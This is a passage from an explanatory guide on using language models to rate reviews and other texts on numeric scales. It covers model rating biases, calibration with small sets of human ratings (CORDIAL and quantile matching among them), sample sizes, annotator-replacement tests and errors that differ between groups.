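The researchers also noticed that Gemma tended to rate sentences about violence, death or crime too negatively, even when the context was positive. This error depends on the topic, so it is not a constant offset. It might lead Gemma to rate favourable reviews of crime novels or war films too low, although the study did not test this.

The ratings given most often seem to differ from model to model. In the study by Licht and colleagues, human scores for fear in the immigration answers had a symmetrical distribution with two peaks. The Qwen models' scores were skewed to one side, while the Llama models' had two uneven peaks. Li, Dou and colleagues found that one of the models they used as graders tended to give a 4. Reordering the score descriptions or renaming the scores changed many individual grades but hardly altered the overall distribution for any model except the small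 Qwen3-8B.

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues described three such preferences in GPT-3. The model favoured the most common answer among the worked examples (majority-label bias), the answers in the last few examples (recency bias), and words that are frequent in the training text (common-token bias). Licht and colleagues cite this work when they suggest that training makes models favour certain numbers.

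In the prompt tests described earlier, rearranging the examples still changed some of the newer models' ratings, although that doesn't show whether the last examples were responsible. GPT-3.5 Turbo also gave more than half of the hotel reviews three stars, which majority-label bias cannot explain because the prompt had ten examples at each star level.

Reversing the scale can help show whether a model favours a number or an opinion. Suppose a model gives too many fours when 5 is the best rating. If it still gives too many fours when 1 is the best, it favours the digit, but if it gives too many twos instead, it favours the verdict "fairly good". *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) uses this kind of reversal and, like the earlier prompt tests, allows for ordinary variation between runs.

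### Base rates

Label skew can also occur because the model doesn't know how common each rating is. Suppose the wording of a review is twice as likely to come from someone who gave four stars as from someone who gave five. On a site with equal numbers of fours and fives, four is the better guess. But if fives are three times as common, the odds of five stars against four are:

(3 / 1) × (1 / 2) = 1.5

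If no other rating is plausible, five stars has a probability of 60% and four stars 40%, so five is more likely even though the text favours four. With the Amazon shares given in the first section, 62% fives and 18% fours, the odds of five stars over four would be about 1.7 to 1. With Trustpilot's 72% and 8%, they would be 4.5 to 1.

A model given one review and no information about the site cannot make this adjustment properly. If it rates only by the wording, it will give too many fours on a site where most ratings are fives, and its ratings will look harsh even if it interprets every review correctly.

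Using the correct base rates does not guarantee the right distribution either. Suppose that of 100 reviews like the one above, 60 have five stars and 40 have four. Five is the most likely rating for each, so a model that maximizes exact matches will give all 100 five stars. It will be right 60 times, the best possible result from that wording, but its ratings will be heavily skewed toward five. Adding up the probabilities instead of the answers gives the correct distribution of 60 fives and 40 fours.

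The best rating for the same review can therefore differ between a benchmark and a real site. On a benchmark with equal numbers of reviews at each star level, four stars is the right choice for this wording, and a model that learned to prefer five from real reviews would seem too lenient. Predicting how skewed a model's ratings will be on a particular site requires a sample with that site's mix of stars.

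## Correcting model ratings with a small set of human ratings

A few dozen or a few hundred human ratings can be enough to correct a model's ratings of a much larger collection, without changing the model. The user fits a short formula or table, called a corrector, to the texts that have both human and model ratings, then applies it to the model's ratings of the other texts. This process is called calibration, and the human ratings are the calibration labels.

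To predict authors' ratings, the user needs ratings from authors, not annotators. A company could ask a random sample of its customers for a numerical rating along with their comment.

Correction methods differ mainly in how many parameters the user has to estimate from the human ratings. A method with more parameters can correct more kinds of error, but the user needs more human ratings to estimate each parameter reliably.

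### Constants, lines and steps

The simplest correction is to add a constant to every model rating, equal to the average gap between the human and model ratings. In the baseball survey, GPT-4.1's ratings were 0.96 points too low on average. The survey figures given earlier imply that the gaps for single comments had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so an estimate of the average gap from 50 human ratings would typically be off by about 0.2 points, which is accurate enough to remove most of the shortfall. But the comments GPT-4.1 rated 10 would then be rated too high, as the previous section explained, and those it rated 6 would still be too low, at 7.0 when the fans' average was 7.4.

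A linear map also multiplies the model's rating m by a slope, so it can widen or narrow the ratings as well as shift them:

corrected rating = a + b × m

The slope b that minimises the squared error is the rise in the human average per model point, about 0.74 for the baseball ratings. The resulting line, roughly 2.7 + 0.74m, turns a 10 into 10.1 and a 6 into 7.1, which is closer to the fans' averages of 9.9 and 7.4 than the constant correction comes. A slope near zero means the model's ratings carry almost no information about the human ones. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggests an alert when the slope may have fallen below about 0.3, because no correction can make such ratings useful.

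A straight line cannot correct a nonlinear error, such as ratings that are right at both ends of the scale and too low in the middle. Isotonic regression can, because it fits any step function that never decreases. It starts with the average human rating at each model rating. Wherever a higher model rating has a lower human average, it merges the two groups and uses their combined average. Suppose people gave an average of 2.6 stars to five reviews that the model rated 2, and an average of 2.2 to ten reviews that it rated 3. The merged group of 15 has an average of 2.33, so isotonic regression changes both ratings to 2.33.

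Isotonic regression never reverses the order of the model's ratings, though it can create ties. It also preserves the average of the labelled sample exactly, as Landesberg and Narayan (2025) note in *Causal Judge Evaluation*.

The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, advises against isotonic regression with far fewer than 1,000 labels because it tends to overfit, or fit accidents of the sample. That advice is for classifiers, whose scores can take many values. Whole-star ratings require estimating at most five averages, so a few hundred labels may well be enough. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, used 330 expert evaluations to calibrate three models that graded medical diagnoses from 1 to 5.

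Rare ratings are the main difficulty. If a model gives two stars to 2% of reviews, a random sample of 300 human-rated reviews will include only about six of those. The user can instead collect human ratings for an equal number of reviews at each model rating. This does not distort the average human rating at each model rating, whereas choosing equal numbers at each human rating would.

### Correcting the score probabilities

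Other correctors change the model's score probabilities instead of a single rating. Temperature scaling fits one number, the temperature τ. It raises each probability to the power 1/τ and divides the results by their total. If a model gives 97% to four stars and 3% to five, a temperature of 2 changes these to 85% and 15%. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that this simple method was often the most effective remedy for overconfident neural networks.

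*Decoupling of neural network calibration measures* (2024) explains that temperature scaling never changes which rating is most likely, so exact match stays the same. Scaling can reduce a model's overconfidence but can't correct ratings that are too harsh. If a model gives three stars a very high probability when most reviewers gave four, scaling can lower that probability, but three stars will still be the most likely rating.

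Ordinal regression can shift the ratings too. In its simplest form, it uses the model's rating m, a slope b and a threshold t(k) for each boundary between ratings:

P(k stars or fewer) = 1 / (1 + e^(b × m − t(k)))

If the slope is 2 and the thresholds are 6.5 (between three and four stars) and 8.5 (between four and five), a model rating of 4 gives an 18% chance of a human rating of three stars or fewer, a 44% chance of four and a 38% chance of five. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, so this method does not assume that all steps between stars are equal. On a five-point scale, it fits five numbers (the slope and four thresholds), which together can correct harshness, compression and unfamiliar base rates. It cannot correct an error at just one of the model's ratings, because the same slope applies along the whole scale.

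A full table of corrections can adjust each model rating by a different amount. For each model rating, it lists the share of reviewers who gave one, two, three, four and five stars. The invented rater from the previous section gives four stars to every review whose author gave three, four or five. It gives 88 fours on the 100 example reviews, and the reviewers gave 68% of those five stars, 23% four and 9% three. Changing every four to a five raises exact match from 32% to 72% and cuts the mean absolute error (MAE) from 0.68 to 0.36 stars. Ones and twos stay as they are, whereas adding a constant would have raised them too. But the corrected ratings include no threes or fours, because even a full table cannot distinguish between reviews that the model rated identically.

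On a five-point scale, such a table has 20 numbers to estimate, since each row must add up to 100%. A related method, Dirichlet calibration, has 30. It calculates each corrected probability from all five of the model's probabilities, so a small probability of five stars can raise the corrected probability of four stars. If the model gives a rating to 2% of texts, getting ten human labels in that rating's row would require labeling about 500 randomly chosen texts.

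### Corrections without human ratings

Some corrections need no labels because they estimate only the model's bias towards certain answers regardless of the text. Zhao and colleagues, who described this bias in GPT-3 in 2021, proposed replacing the text with "N/A" and recording the probability the model gives each answer. Differences between these probabilities cannot come from the text, so the method divides the model's probabilities for real texts by them. A variant called domain-context calibration uses random words from real texts instead of "N/A".

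Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, argue that such inputs are not always neutral, and use the model's average probabilities over a batch of real texts:

corrected p(r) ∝ p(r) / average p(r)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need dividing by their total. About ten unlabelled texts were enough for good results. Across 13 language tasks, average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 74.4% for a small PaLM 2 model and from 75.2% to 81.1% for a large one. Only one of these tasks was sentiment classification. It had two classes, and accuracy on it rose by about two or three percentage points.

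Dividing each rating's probability by its average pushes the model towards using every rating equally often. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) also assumes that labels are equally common, but acknowledges that this is often false. It is badly false for most star ratings. Suppose a model's average probabilities are 65% for five stars, 20% for four and 5% for each of the others, which is about right for the site. If the model gives one review 60% for five stars, 30% for four and 10% for three, the correction changes these to 21%, 34% and 45%. The review's most likely rating then drops from five stars, which was sensible, to three.

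A user who knows how common each rating is can multiply the results by those shares before dividing by the total. In this example, that cancels the damage because the model's averages were already right. Zhou and colleagues also offer a version whose strength can be adjusted from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction) and beyond. Choosing the strength with labelled data raised average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3%. On skewed star ratings, the best strength may often be close to zero.

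### CORDIAL

In September 2026, Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026), in *CORDIAL*, proposed a corrector designed for ordered scales and very few labels. It has five numbers, each of which matches a familiar kind of error. The calculation is easiest to follow with the stars numbered from 0 to 4, so that three stars is position 2:

1. Soften the model's probabilities with a temperature τ.
2. For each position y on the scale, calculate a corrected centre, s × y + d. The offset d shifts the ratings up or down, and the gain s stretches them (above 1) or contracts them (below 1).
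3. Spread probability around that centre in a bell shape. The weight of position z is e^(−κ × (z − centre)²), divided by the total for all positions. A high concentration κ makes the bell narrow.
4. Average these bells, weighted by the softened probabilities from the first step.
5. Mix in the base rates of the labelled sample. The strength ρ is the share of the final answer that comes from the model.

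Suppose the model is certain of three stars, the offset is half a star upward, the gain is 1 and the concentration is 1. The centre is then 2.5, halfway between three and four stars. Leaving out the base rates for now, the probabilities are:

| Stars | Distance from centre | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.002 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.105 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.779 | 44% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.779 | 44% |
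| 5 | 1.5 | 0.105 | 6% |

With a strength of 0.9 and the base rates of the Amazon reviews described earlier, the probability of five stars rises to 12%, while the probabilities of three and four stars fall to 40% and 41%. A simpler corrector that only mixed the model's answer with base rates could never give four stars more than its base rate of 18%. The offset lets probability move to a neighbouring rating.

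Five numbers are still hard to estimate from ten labels. CORDIAL therefore starts from the assumption that the model needs little correction, and averages the predictions from 300 plausible sets of values instead of using only the best-fitting set. Averaging helped with ten labels or fewer and made no difference with 100 or more.

The researchers tested the method on Amazon reviews of digital music, beauty products and software, and on CMU-MOSEI, a collection of transcribed video clips of people giving opinions. They used three Qwen2.5 models and one Llama 3.1 model, all open. Before correction, the most likely rating from the main model, Qwen2.5 7B, was right for 75% of the music reviews, 66% of the beauty reviews, 68% of the software reviews and 32% of the clips, which are rated on a seven-level sentiment scale.

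Reviewers tended to give more stars than the model did, but the human ratings of the spoken clips were closer to neutral than the model's. Part of the difference may come from the human ratings, since each clip's label is an average, and averages seldom reach the ends of a scale. Because the model's errors went in opposite directions on the two kinds of text, a correction learned from reviews could make its ratings of spoken opinions worse.

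The main measure was log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the correct rating. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 1% gives 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the average a lot. The table shows the main model's log loss with 20 labels and then with 200.

| Corrector | Music | Beauty | Software | Video clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 2.05 | 2.09 | 5.81 |
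| Temperature scaling | 0.69; 0.54 | 0.77; 0.74 | 0.79; 0.76 | 1.68; 1.66 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.79; 0.45 | 0.79; 0.57 | 1.03; 0.72 | 1.54; 1.19 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.98; 0.45 | 1.18; 0.54 | 1.31; 0.66 | 2.02; 1.22 |
| CORDIAL | 0.47; 0.42 | 0.60; 0.54 | 0.72; 0.66 | 1.33; 1.17 |

Giving every star level a probability of 20% would result in a log loss of 1.61. On beauty and software reviews, the model's uncorrected probabilities had a higher log loss than that, even though its top choice was right about two-thirds of the time. The model gave its top choice an average probability of between 92% and 96% across the test collections, far above its accuracy.

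CORDIAL had the lowest log loss of nine correctors in 76 of 80 combinations of model, collection and number of labels (5 to 100). In the other four, it trailed by at most 0.006. But these results come from combining several versions of the five-number corrector with three standard methods, including temperature scaling and ordinal regression. On music with 20 labels, the three standard methods combined without the five-number corrector had a log loss of 0.52, compared with 0.47 for CORDIAL. With 100 labels, CORDIAL's lead over the three methods combined was 0.016 or less on every collection.

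CORDIAL's most likely ratings were also no more accurate than those of the three standard methods combined. Its extra benefit is in the probabilities, so someone who only needs a single whole-star rating per review has little reason to prefer it to a simpler combination.

CORDIAL also preserves the order of the model's ratings more reliably than Dirichlet calibration does. With 20 labels, a higher model rating led to a noticeably lower prediction in 45% to 70% of Dirichlet fits, depending on the collection, compared with at most 10% of CORDIAL fits.

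### Matching the distribution or the individual ratings

In November 2026, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, proposed a corrector with a different aim, to reproduce the human rating distribution. They adapted quantile matching, an older technique for putting test scores on a common scale. If G(m) is the share of texts that the model rated m or lower, and F(h) is the share that people rated h or lower, then:

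corrected rating = the lowest h for which F(h) is at least G(m)

The harsh rater used earlier to compare measures of agreement gives one star too few to every review except those with one star. On the 100 example reviews, quantile matching corrects it like this:

| Model's rating | G(m) | Corrected rating | F of the corrected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 3 | 40% | 4 | 40% |
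| 2 | 20% | 3 | 20% |
| 1 | 12% | 2 | 12% |

Exact match rises from 8% to 92%. Only the eight one-star reviews end up with the wrong rating, because the model gave them the same rating as the two-star reviews.

The formula uses only the two distributions, so the human ratings don't have to be matched to particular texts. Older ratings from the same site could be used if standards have not changed. But for the same reason, quantile matching could produce a perfect distribution even from useless ratings, such as those of the shuffling rater described earlier.

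Matching the distribution can also increase the error on individual reviews. Suppose the model's fractional scores for the 100 similarly worded reviews from the previous section, 60 with five stars and 40 with four, differ only by chance. Giving them all five stars produces 40 errors of one star. Quantile matching instead gives four stars to the 40 with the lowest scores and five to the other 60. On average, 24 of the fours and 24 of the fives will be wrong, for a total of 48 errors. The distribution now matches the human one, but the MAE has risen from 0.40 to 0.48.

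The size of this cost depends on how well the model's ratings correlate with the human ones. Let r be the Pearson correlation and s the standard deviation of the human ratings. If both sets of ratings have distributions of the same shape, the root mean squared errors are:

best linear correction: s × √(1 − r²)

matched distribution: s × √(2 × (1 − r))

With the baseball survey's correlation of 0.82, the two errors are 0.57s and 0.60s, so matching adds little error. With a correlation of 0.5, they are 0.87s and 1.00s. Matched ratings are then no more accurate, by this measure, than giving every text the average human rating, which also produces an error of s.

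Subasic and colleagues at the freelance marketplace Upwork compared 17 methods for correcting model ratings on five collections of human ratings from 1 to 5. The rated texts were AI outputs, such as summaries and chatbot answers, not reviews. GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B rated them. The table gives median results, with the first row calculated from the reported improvements. Earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how far the distribution of corrected ratings is from the distribution of human ratings.

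| Corrector | MAE | EMD | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Linear map | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Quantile matching on score probabilities | 0.53 | 0.24 | 55% |

Isotonic regression cut the individual error by about a quarter but made the distribution slightly less like the human one. Its ratings vary less than the human ones, as any calibrated rater's do. Quantile matching improved both measures, perhaps because much of the original error came from scores that were generally too high or too low.

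Quantile matching's small lead in MAE is less certain. The study refitted quantile matching as each new label arrived and seems to report the best result from those fits, but it fitted isotonic regression only once. This gave quantile matching more chances to get a good result on the test data.

The median Spearman correlation between model and human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. A corrector that never reverses the order of the model's ratings can change this correlation only by creating or removing ties. These methods are therefore of almost no use to someone who only wants to sort reviews from worst to best.

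Corrected ratings are also unreliable for counting texts above a threshold, even when their average matches the human one. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared ratings from 33 language model setups with workers' ratings of AI answers on workplace tasks. Workers used a nine-point scale on which 7 or more meant acceptable. After isotonic regression, the model averages were within 0.003 points of the workers' average in every setup with near-complete data. But the share of acceptable answers, calculated by counting corrected scores of 7 or more, was off by a median of 10.7 percentage points.

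The reason is that an average doesn't show how widely the ratings vary. If humans gave five stars to half the reviews with a certain model rating and two stars to the other half, the corrected rating for all of them is 3.5, and a count of reviews with four stars or more includes none of them, though half belong in it. Lyu and Thompson reduced the error to at most 0.1 points by fitting the corrector to whether each answer was acceptable. Similarly, a company that reports the share of customers who would give four or five stars should fit its corrector to whether each human rating is at least four stars.

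### How many human ratings to collect

Morandi compared a linear map with a small neural network that can fit any smooth correction. The experiment used 1,700 AI answers, 200 of them for testing. GPT-4's scores stood in for human ratings, and the ratings to be corrected came from a formula that made them harsh, noisy and nonlinear. The distribution gap in the table is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same.

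| Corrector | Labels | MAE | Distribution gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| Linear map | 100 | 0.356 | 0.031 |
| Linear map | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.037 |
| Neural network | 100 | 0.340 | 0.058 |
| Neural network | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.026 |

Morandi concludes that the linear map is the better choice with about 100 labels and the neural network with 1,000 or more. Only the distribution gap supports choosing the linear map with 100 labels, since the neural network had the lower MAE at both sizes. That support is doubtful, because when Morandi repeated the linear fit on 50 random versions of the data, the average gap with 100 labels was 0.060, about the same as the neural network's result from a single run.

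Morandi estimates that a linear map stops improving after 30 to 50 labels, and increasing the number from 100 to 1,500 brought no gain. The evidence for the neural network's advantage with 1,500 labels is weaker. That advantage may not carry over to real ratings, because Morandi deliberately included a curved error that a line cannot fit.

CORDIAL's results show a clearer switch. Dirichlet calibration first took a definite lead at 500 labels on beauty and software, 1,000 on music and 2,000 on the video clips. Wang, Wang and Halgamuge explain this with a simple approximation: each number that a corrector has to fit adds about 1/(2n) to its log loss, where n is the number of labels. With 100 labels, this costs Dirichlet calibration 30/200 = 0.15 and a five-number corrector 0.025. If the flexible method would be better by δ with unlimited labels, it should take the lead at about:

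n = (30 − 5) / (2δ)

On music, Dirichlet calibration led by 0.018 with 2,000 labels. Using this lead as δ in the formula puts the switch at about 700 labels. All four estimates were within a factor of two of the observed switch. However, a user cannot know δ before collecting the labels, so the formula is more useful for understanding the switch than for planning.

For most projects, 100 to 200 human labels seem a sensible start. Subasic and colleagues found that stopping at 200 labels left a corrector's error 5% to 6% above its lowest level, and stopping at 100 left it about 9% above. When they fitted correctors once to a fixed set of labels, using ten times as many labels reduced the MAE by only 4.3%. How well correction worked depended more on the dataset than on the choice of corrector. No corrector worked well on BiGGen Bench, which has different grading criteria for each item, and the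 researchers recommend a separate correction for each task. For reviews, that could mean fitting separate corrections for hotels and phone apps if there are enough labels for both.

Labels from related texts can partly make up for a shortage of labels. When CORDIAL took its starting values from other collections, log loss on the Amazon reviews fell by an average of 0.017 with five labels and 0.003 with 100. On the video clips, starting values learned from reviews made the results slightly worse with the fewest labels, as expected given that the errors on clips and reviews are in opposite directions.

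The same labels could also go into the prompt as worked examples. With 20 to 100 examples, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy ranged from 6 percentage points below CORDIAL's to 2 points above it, but its log loss was 2.3 to 3.3 times as high. Examples in the prompt may therefore be enough for whole-star ratings, but fitting a corrector is better when the probabilities will be used.

Calibration can also make a cheaper model good enough. In tests by Subasic and colleagues, correction closed 84% of the gap in average MAE between GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5, bringing them within 0.023 points of each other. Much smaller models remained further behind.

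### Adjusting for each author

All these correctors treat generous and strict reviewers alike. *User Bias Removal in Review Score Prediction* (2016) addressed this by estimating how far each user's scores tended to differ from other people's, removing that difference, and training one model on the adjusted scores. This improved predictions with all three text representations tested. Some earlier work had trained a separate model for each user, which requires many reviews per person.

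With a language model, the simplest version compares an author's earlier star ratings with the corrected model ratings of the same reviews, and adds the average gap to future ones. After only one or two reviews, that average is mostly noise, so it needs shrinking towards zero. If v is the variance of a single gap around the author's usual gap, w is the variance of the usual gap between authors, and n is the number of earlier reviews:

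shift = average gap × n / (n + v/w)

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.8 stars for single gaps and 0.4 stars for authors' usual gaps, so v/w is 4. If an author's ratings have averaged 0.6 stars above the model's, the shift is 0.12 stars after one review, 0.30 after four and 0.45 after 12.

CORDIAL applies a similar shift to the whole set of probabilities. Wang, Wang and Halgamuge first fitted the general correction with 1,000 labels, then tested the shifts on repeat reviewers, taking each person's reviews in the order they were written. Once a reviewer had at least 11 earlier reviews, the shift reduced log loss by 0.100 on music, 0.046 on beauty and 0.044 on software. A reduction of 0.05 means the probability of the correct rating rose by about 5% of its previous value on average, for example from 60% to 63%. The shift also worked better than giving each reviewer a separate temperature,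 which fits the idea that people differ in how high they rate and not just in how predictable they are.

An organisation that surveys the same people regularly could build up the necessary record by asking for a number each time.

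## Checks before the ratings are used

A model that rates one collection of reviews well may still give the wrong answer to a question about another. The most direct check is to compare its ratings with human ones on the texts in question. A sensible order for the work is:

1. Decide what the ratings are for and how large an error would matter.
2. Draw a random sample of the texts and collect human ratings for it, with extra texts from the rare star levels.
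3. Set part of the sample aside as a test set.
4. Use the rest to choose a prompt and model and to fit any corrector.
5. Measure the errors on the test set, separately for each star level and for each group of texts that the analysis will compare.
6. Repeat the analysis with other prompts and models.
7. Check again whenever the model version or the source of the texts changes.

### Purpose and sample

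Which errors matter depends on how the ratings will be used. If a company only wants to sort reviews from worst to best, ratings that are all one star too low don't change the order. If it reports average satisfaction, the average will also be one star too low, while scattered errors on single reviews mostly cancel out. A company that wants to find very unhappy customers needs to know how many of the texts the model flags come from such customers, and how many of these customers the model misses.

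A random sample may contain very few one-star or two-star texts. As when fitting a corrector, the user can take extra texts from among those the model rated low, but must then reweight the results. Suppose the model gives one or two stars to 1,000 of 10,000 texts and three or more to the other 9,000. The user collects human ratings for 100 texts from each group. They are higher than the model's by an average of 0.60 stars in the low group and 0.20 in the high group. The plain average of all 200 gaps is 0.40, but the low group makes up only a tenth of the texts, so the correct estimate is:

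0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.24 stars

Oversampling makes this estimate less precise. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.0 in both groups, the margin of error is 0.18 stars, compared with 0.14 for 200 texts drawn at random from the whole collection. Oversampling is worthwhile only if the user cares about the low ratings themselves.

The test set guards against mistaking a lucky score for a better prompt. Suppose ten prompts would each match the human rating exactly 65% of the time in the long run, and a user tests them all on the same 100 texts. If their errors were independent, the best prompt would score about 72% by chance. In practice, the errors tend to occur on the same texts, so the exaggeration is smaller, but only fresh texts can show how large it is.

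### Sample sizes

For an average, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the gaps between human and model ratings, and n is the number of human ratings. For a share p, such as exact match, √(p × (1 − p)) replaces s.

| Human ratings | Margin for the mean error, s = 1.0 | Margin for an exact match of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.28 stars | ±14 points |
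| 100 | ±0.20 stars | ±10 points |
| 200 | ±0.14 stars | ±7 points |
| 400 | ±0.10 stars | ±5 points |
| 1,600 | ±0.05 stars | ±2 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many ratings. A few hundred ratings are enough to detect that a model is a quarter of a star too harsh, but not to show that a model's average error is below 0.05 stars.

Agreement on a rare star level is much more expensive to measure. GPT-4 matched 60% of the two-star app reviews described earlier, and these made up 4% of the collection. To estimate such a figure to within 10 points, the user needs this many two-star reviews:

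1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92

Finding 92 two-star reviews by random sampling would take about 92 / 0.04 = 2,300 human ratings. To measure how often the model recognises a two-star review, the sample must include texts to which the model gave other ratings, because some of the two-star reviews are among them. Human ratings for 92 texts that the model rated two stars would only measure how often its two-star ratings are right. Treating one and two stars as a single class requires fewer human ratings. Together they made up 21% of the app reviews, so about 440 random texts would contain 92 of them.

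### When human readers disagree

If several people have rated each text, the model can be judged against how much they disagree. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses this disagreement to decide whether a model can replace a human rater. The test leaves out one rater at a time and compares how close that rater and the model each come to the remaining raters. For ratings, it measures closeness by the root mean squared difference.

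Suppose three readers give a review 3, 4 and 5 stars and the model gives it 4. When the reader who gave 5 is left out, the model's distance from the remaining ratings, 3 and 4, is √((1 + 0) / 2) = 0.71. The distance for the reader who gave 5 is √((4 + 1) / 2) = 1.58, so the model is closer. When the reader who gave 4 is left out instead, both distances are 1.00, and the tie counts in favour of both.

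Over all the texts, let P(model) be the share on which the model is at least as close as the left-out reader, and P(reader) the share on which the reader is at least as close as the model. The model beats that reader if the data show, with statistical confidence, that:

P(model) > P(reader) − ε

The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when the readers are crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if it beats at least half of the readers after a correction for multiple comparisons. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three readers and 50 to 100 texts, although an allowance of 0.1 often requires 100 to 150.

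One of the ten test collections contains 711 restaurant reviews that crowd workers had rated from one to five stars. All six models passed the test on these reviews. GPT-4o beat 90% of the readers, and the small model Mistral 7B beat exactly half. In most other collections, the result depends heavily on the allowance. Nearly all models passed when it was above 0.3 and failed when it was below 0.05, though the restaurant ratings were an exception at the low end. Anyone using the test should therefore choose the allowance before seeing the results.

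Calderon and colleagues also prove that a rater who always gives the readers' average would win or tie every comparison. Averages vary less than single ratings, so a model could pass the test easily and still give too few ones and fives. The rating distribution therefore needs a separate check.

Each reader also has to rate at least 30 texts, which rules out collections where many people rate a few texts each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removes that requirement. The test draws three human ratings for each text, replaces one at random with the model's, and measures how much the agreement among the three changes, repeating this on many random resamples of the texts. The model passes if it is clear that the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%. About 100 texts are often enough.

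Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with any number of raters. On restaurant reviews from the same source, human agreement was 0.72, which leaves a disagreement of 0.28, so a model could lower agreement to about 0.69 and still be acceptable. All 11 models, including Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, raised it to between 0.77 and 0.79. Star ratings seem to be one of the easier tasks. Across 20 collections of text, images, audio and video, models passed in only 71 of 201 cases. On ratings of how lonely a writer seemed, human agreement was 0.90, and the best model lowered it to 0.61.

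Neither test can detect mistakes that the model shares with human readers, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge this about their own test. This is a serious limitation when the model is used to estimate the ratings that authors gave. If human readers also guess a point too low on the baseball comments, a model with the same fault will pass. Passing therefore justifies using the model in place of hired readers, but not in place of authors' own ratings.

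Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to separate errors caused by an ambiguous task from errors caused by the model. They start with texts that already have an agreed rating and ask two more people to rate 20 to 40 of them. They then count errors of one point separately from errors of two or more, since the larger ones are more likely to mean that the rater misunderstood the text. If h is the human error rate and m the model's, the part of the model's error rate that they attribute to the task is:

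h × m / (h + m)

Suppose a model is off by one star on 25% of reviews and by more on 10%, while people are off by one star on 30% and by more on 5%. By the formula, the task accounts for about 14 of the 25 percentage points of one-star errors, but only about 3 of the 10 points of larger errors. A better prompt or model could therefore remove a larger share of the larger errors.

The counts are useful, but the formula is hard to justify. When people and the model make equally many errors, it attributes half of the model's errors to the model and half to the task, even if both were wrong on exactly the same texts. The formula also tends to keep the task's part stable when the model improves. With a human error rate of 10%, cutting the model's from 30% to 20% lowers the task's part only from 7.5% to 6.7%. This weakens the support Xu and colleagues see for their method in their finding that the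 task's part changed by less than 1% between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 on four educational tasks. Checking whether people and the model get the same texts wrong would be more informative.

### Errors that differ between groups

High agreement does not guarantee a correct comparison. If a model rates the reviews of two products, the difference it shows is:

true difference + (mean error on product A − mean error on product B)

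Suppose products A and B both have a true average of 4.0 stars. The model rates 90% of A's reviews and 70% of B's correctly, and all its mistakes are one star too low. With equally many reviews of each product, exact match is 80% and within-one agreement is 100%, both excellent results. But the model's average rating is 3.9 for A and 3.7 for B. With 5,000 reviews of each product and a standard deviation of 1 star, the margin of error on that difference is only 0.04, so the false difference looks statistically certain, and adding more reviews would shrink the margin without correcting the error.

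If a model scores violence as negative, as Gemma tended to, its ratings could make thrillers seem less popular than cookbooks.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses simulated medical records to demonstrate the problem. Half of 10,000 patients receive a new drug, and a rater labels whether each record mentions a side effect. The drug's true effect is 1.0 on the scale of the paper's statistical model.

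| Simulated rater | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more side effects among patients on the drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more side effects among the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate of the three raters gives the estimate closest to the true effect. Its random errors make the effect look weaker than it is, but the other two raters distort it more, in opposite directions.

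Measuring the mean error separately in each group solves this problem but takes many more human ratings. With 100 for each product and a standard deviation of 1.0 in the gaps, the margin on the difference between the two mean errors is 1.96 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.28 stars, which is too wide to detect the false difference of 0.2 in the example. Reducing the margin to 0.10 would take about 770 human ratings for each product.

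*Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends that anyone applying an existing correction to a new group or period collect a few trusted ratings there and test whether the average remaining error is still zero. In its experiment on chatbot answers, a correction learned from one chatbot also worked for three others but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, and the check detected the failure. The trusted ratings came from GPT-5 rather than people, so the experiment tests the statistical method more than agreement with human judgment.

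Groups of readers can differ too. Omar and colleagues tested models on a collection of conversations that people had rated for safety. Four models passed with all readers pooled, but only one of them passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race.

### How often the model or prompt changes a finding

The largest study of this question is *Large Language Model Hacking*, by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025). They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, using 18 models and several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted a conclusion from the model labels as wrong if it differed from the human-label result in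 statistical significance or direction.

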